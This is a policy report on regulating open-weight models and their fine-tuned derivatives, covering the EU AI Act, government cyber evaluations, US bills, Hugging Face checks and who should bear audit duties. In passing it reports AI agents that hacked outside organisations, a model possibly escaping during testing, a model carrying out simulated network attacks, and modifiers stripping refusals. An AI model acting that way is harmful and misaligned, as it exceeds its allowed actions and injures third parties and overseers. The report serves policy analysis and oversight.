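The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not alter the duties of general-purpose model providers, but they include a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December to comply. The ban covers systems designed to make such material, systems released without reasonable measures to prevent it, and people who use a system to make it.

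This approach suits added risk better than a compute threshold does, because an adapter trained on a home computer can do as much harm here as a huge model. But the ban applies to AI systems, and someone who publishes only an adapter might argue that it is not a system because it cannot run without a base model.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

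The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but that the Commission did not publish the full list. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. That is about one for each company contacted, and far too few to check many derivatives.

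By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The case concerns the companies' own models, but it could affect when open-weight models are audited. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Under the guidelines, however, developers are expected to notify the Commission before training ends if they can foresee that a model will pass the threshold. If regulators could act only once a model was on the market, they would be too late to stop an open-weight release.

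### What government evaluators have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It then assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June.

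CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, including in a simulated attack on a company's network whose later steps were longer and more specialised. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. CAISI also scored Kimi K3 at 32%, higher than GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, which tracks a model's progress through the stages of turning a software flaw into a working attack.

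These are all developers' own releases. For cybersecurity, it makes sense that the agencies focus on the most capable models, but such models are usually too big for most people to fine-tune. The results therefore apply more to hosted use than to large families of derivatives. They also don't show how a version fine-tuned for hacking would perform.

Testing derivatives would be a modest addition to this work. The agencies have already tested Kimi K3. They could run the same simulated attack on its most popular quantised copy and on a version with its refusals removed, then report how much of the original result carries over. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluations when the federal government buys AI. A buyer can insist on a test of the exact model it will run, including any modifications.

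### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. That draft required "large frontier developers" to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the frontier-model section as a separate bill on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). If the new bill keeps the focus on large developers, it would cover a company that releases a frontier model's weights but almost none of the people who modify them.

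Two other proposals go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. All three proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

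Approval before release would fit open-weight base models well, because they cannot be withdrawn later. It would be hard to apply to derivatives unless the law defined which ones count as new models. Liability law must similarly settle who is responsible if a modifier removes a model's refusals and the model then does something that neither the modifier nor the original developer wanted.

Huxiu notes that California's SB 53 counts retraining toward a model's cumulative compute. If a definition adds the compute used to modify a model to the compute the original developer used to train it, even a $1 fine-tune of a frontier model could count as a frontier model. Limiting the main duties to large companies spares small developers this burden, but it also exempts a small group that releases a dangerous modification.

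### What the platform checks

Hugging Face can see new derivatives more easily than any regulator, since people upload them to its Hub. The Hub documentation describes automatic scans for malware, leaked passwords and access keys, and unsafe code in pickle files, an older format that can run code when opened. These scans look for file flaws that derivatives rarely inherit. They do not test behaviour, so a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests can pass them all.

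Hugging Face removes models that break its content rules, though sometimes slowly, and does not require uploaders to name a parent model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who uploads it, not the company that hosts the repository. Hugging Face offers uploaders a guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, and an application that shows which duties may apply to them.

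An honest uploader could fill in a required parent field in a few seconds. The platform could check a sample of declarations against the weights and ask uploaders whether they had deliberately removed any safeguards. Some people would lie or move to another site, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people. Even so, auditors would have a much better list to sample from, and hobbyists would not have to run any tests.

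### Base models from another jurisdiction

EU law covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, but providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt. The Commission treats limits based on the number of users as incompatible with the open-source exemption. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the developers who use these licences may need a representative and full documentation.

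A developer can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU from its model's distribution and use. A European company that builds the model into a product anyway then becomes the provider and is responsible for documenting a model it did not train, perhaps without access to the training data.

Testing is easier than enforcement, because anyone with the hardware can test published weights without the developer's help. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that EU agencies have been evaluating these models on secure infrastructure. But if they found a backdoor, they could not make the developer repair it unless the developer had some reason to cooperate. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Recalling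 open weights might remove the official files from a website, but not the copies on people's computers or the derivatives made from them.

The House committee emphasises that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, which makes it harder to trace than a piece of foreign equipment. Without weight comparisons like modelDNA's, a national ban on a base model would therefore apply mainly to people who label their models honestly.

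### Who should bear the duty

The case for putting the duty to audit on base developers is largely practical. There are few of them, they have staff and computers, and regulators usually know who they are. They can test a model before release and fix the faults they find. If thousands of modifiers each had to test for the same inherited fault, most of the work would be wasted.

Base developers can fairly reply that they cannot control what strangers do with their weights, such as training an image generator to reproduce a neighbour's face. Heavy liability for such uses might lead some developers to stop releasing weights, which would end the outside testing that open weights allow.

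The case for assigning audits to modifiers is that they know what they changed. Someone who trains a medical assistant has the training data and knows the intended users, so they can test for a loss of safety much more directly than the base developer can. Modifiers also create the added risks, and a rule that exempts them gives them little reason to test for those risks.

A general duty would be expensive and hard to enforce, however. Wei and colleagues' graph has 513,679 fine-tunes and adapters. At $1,000 each, testing them all would cost about $514 million, mostly for models with hardly any users. Students and hobbyists would either stop publishing or ignore the rule. People who remove safeguards on purpose would not report themselves, and many could publish anonymously from another country.

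It would be more reasonable to require testing only for models with at least a certain number of users. If 14.4% of these models had at least 200 downloads, the same share as across all of Hugging Face, testing only those would cost about $74 million. A higher cut-off would cost less, but any cut-off based on use would miss rarely downloaded models that do serious harm. For those, it makes more sense to ban particular uses, as the EU has done with sexual images, and to have a public body look for violations.

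The one-third rule keeps hobbyists out of the system, but it is a poor guide to which modifications need testing. A company could exceed the limit by training a model on trillions of tokens of harmless Finnish text, while someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing all of a model's refusals would stay far below it. Regulators could keep the compute threshold for documentation, but decide which derivatives need safety testing based on how many people use them and whether their makers weakened the safeguards. Base developers would still have to test for the faults and unlocked abilities that derivatives are likely to share.
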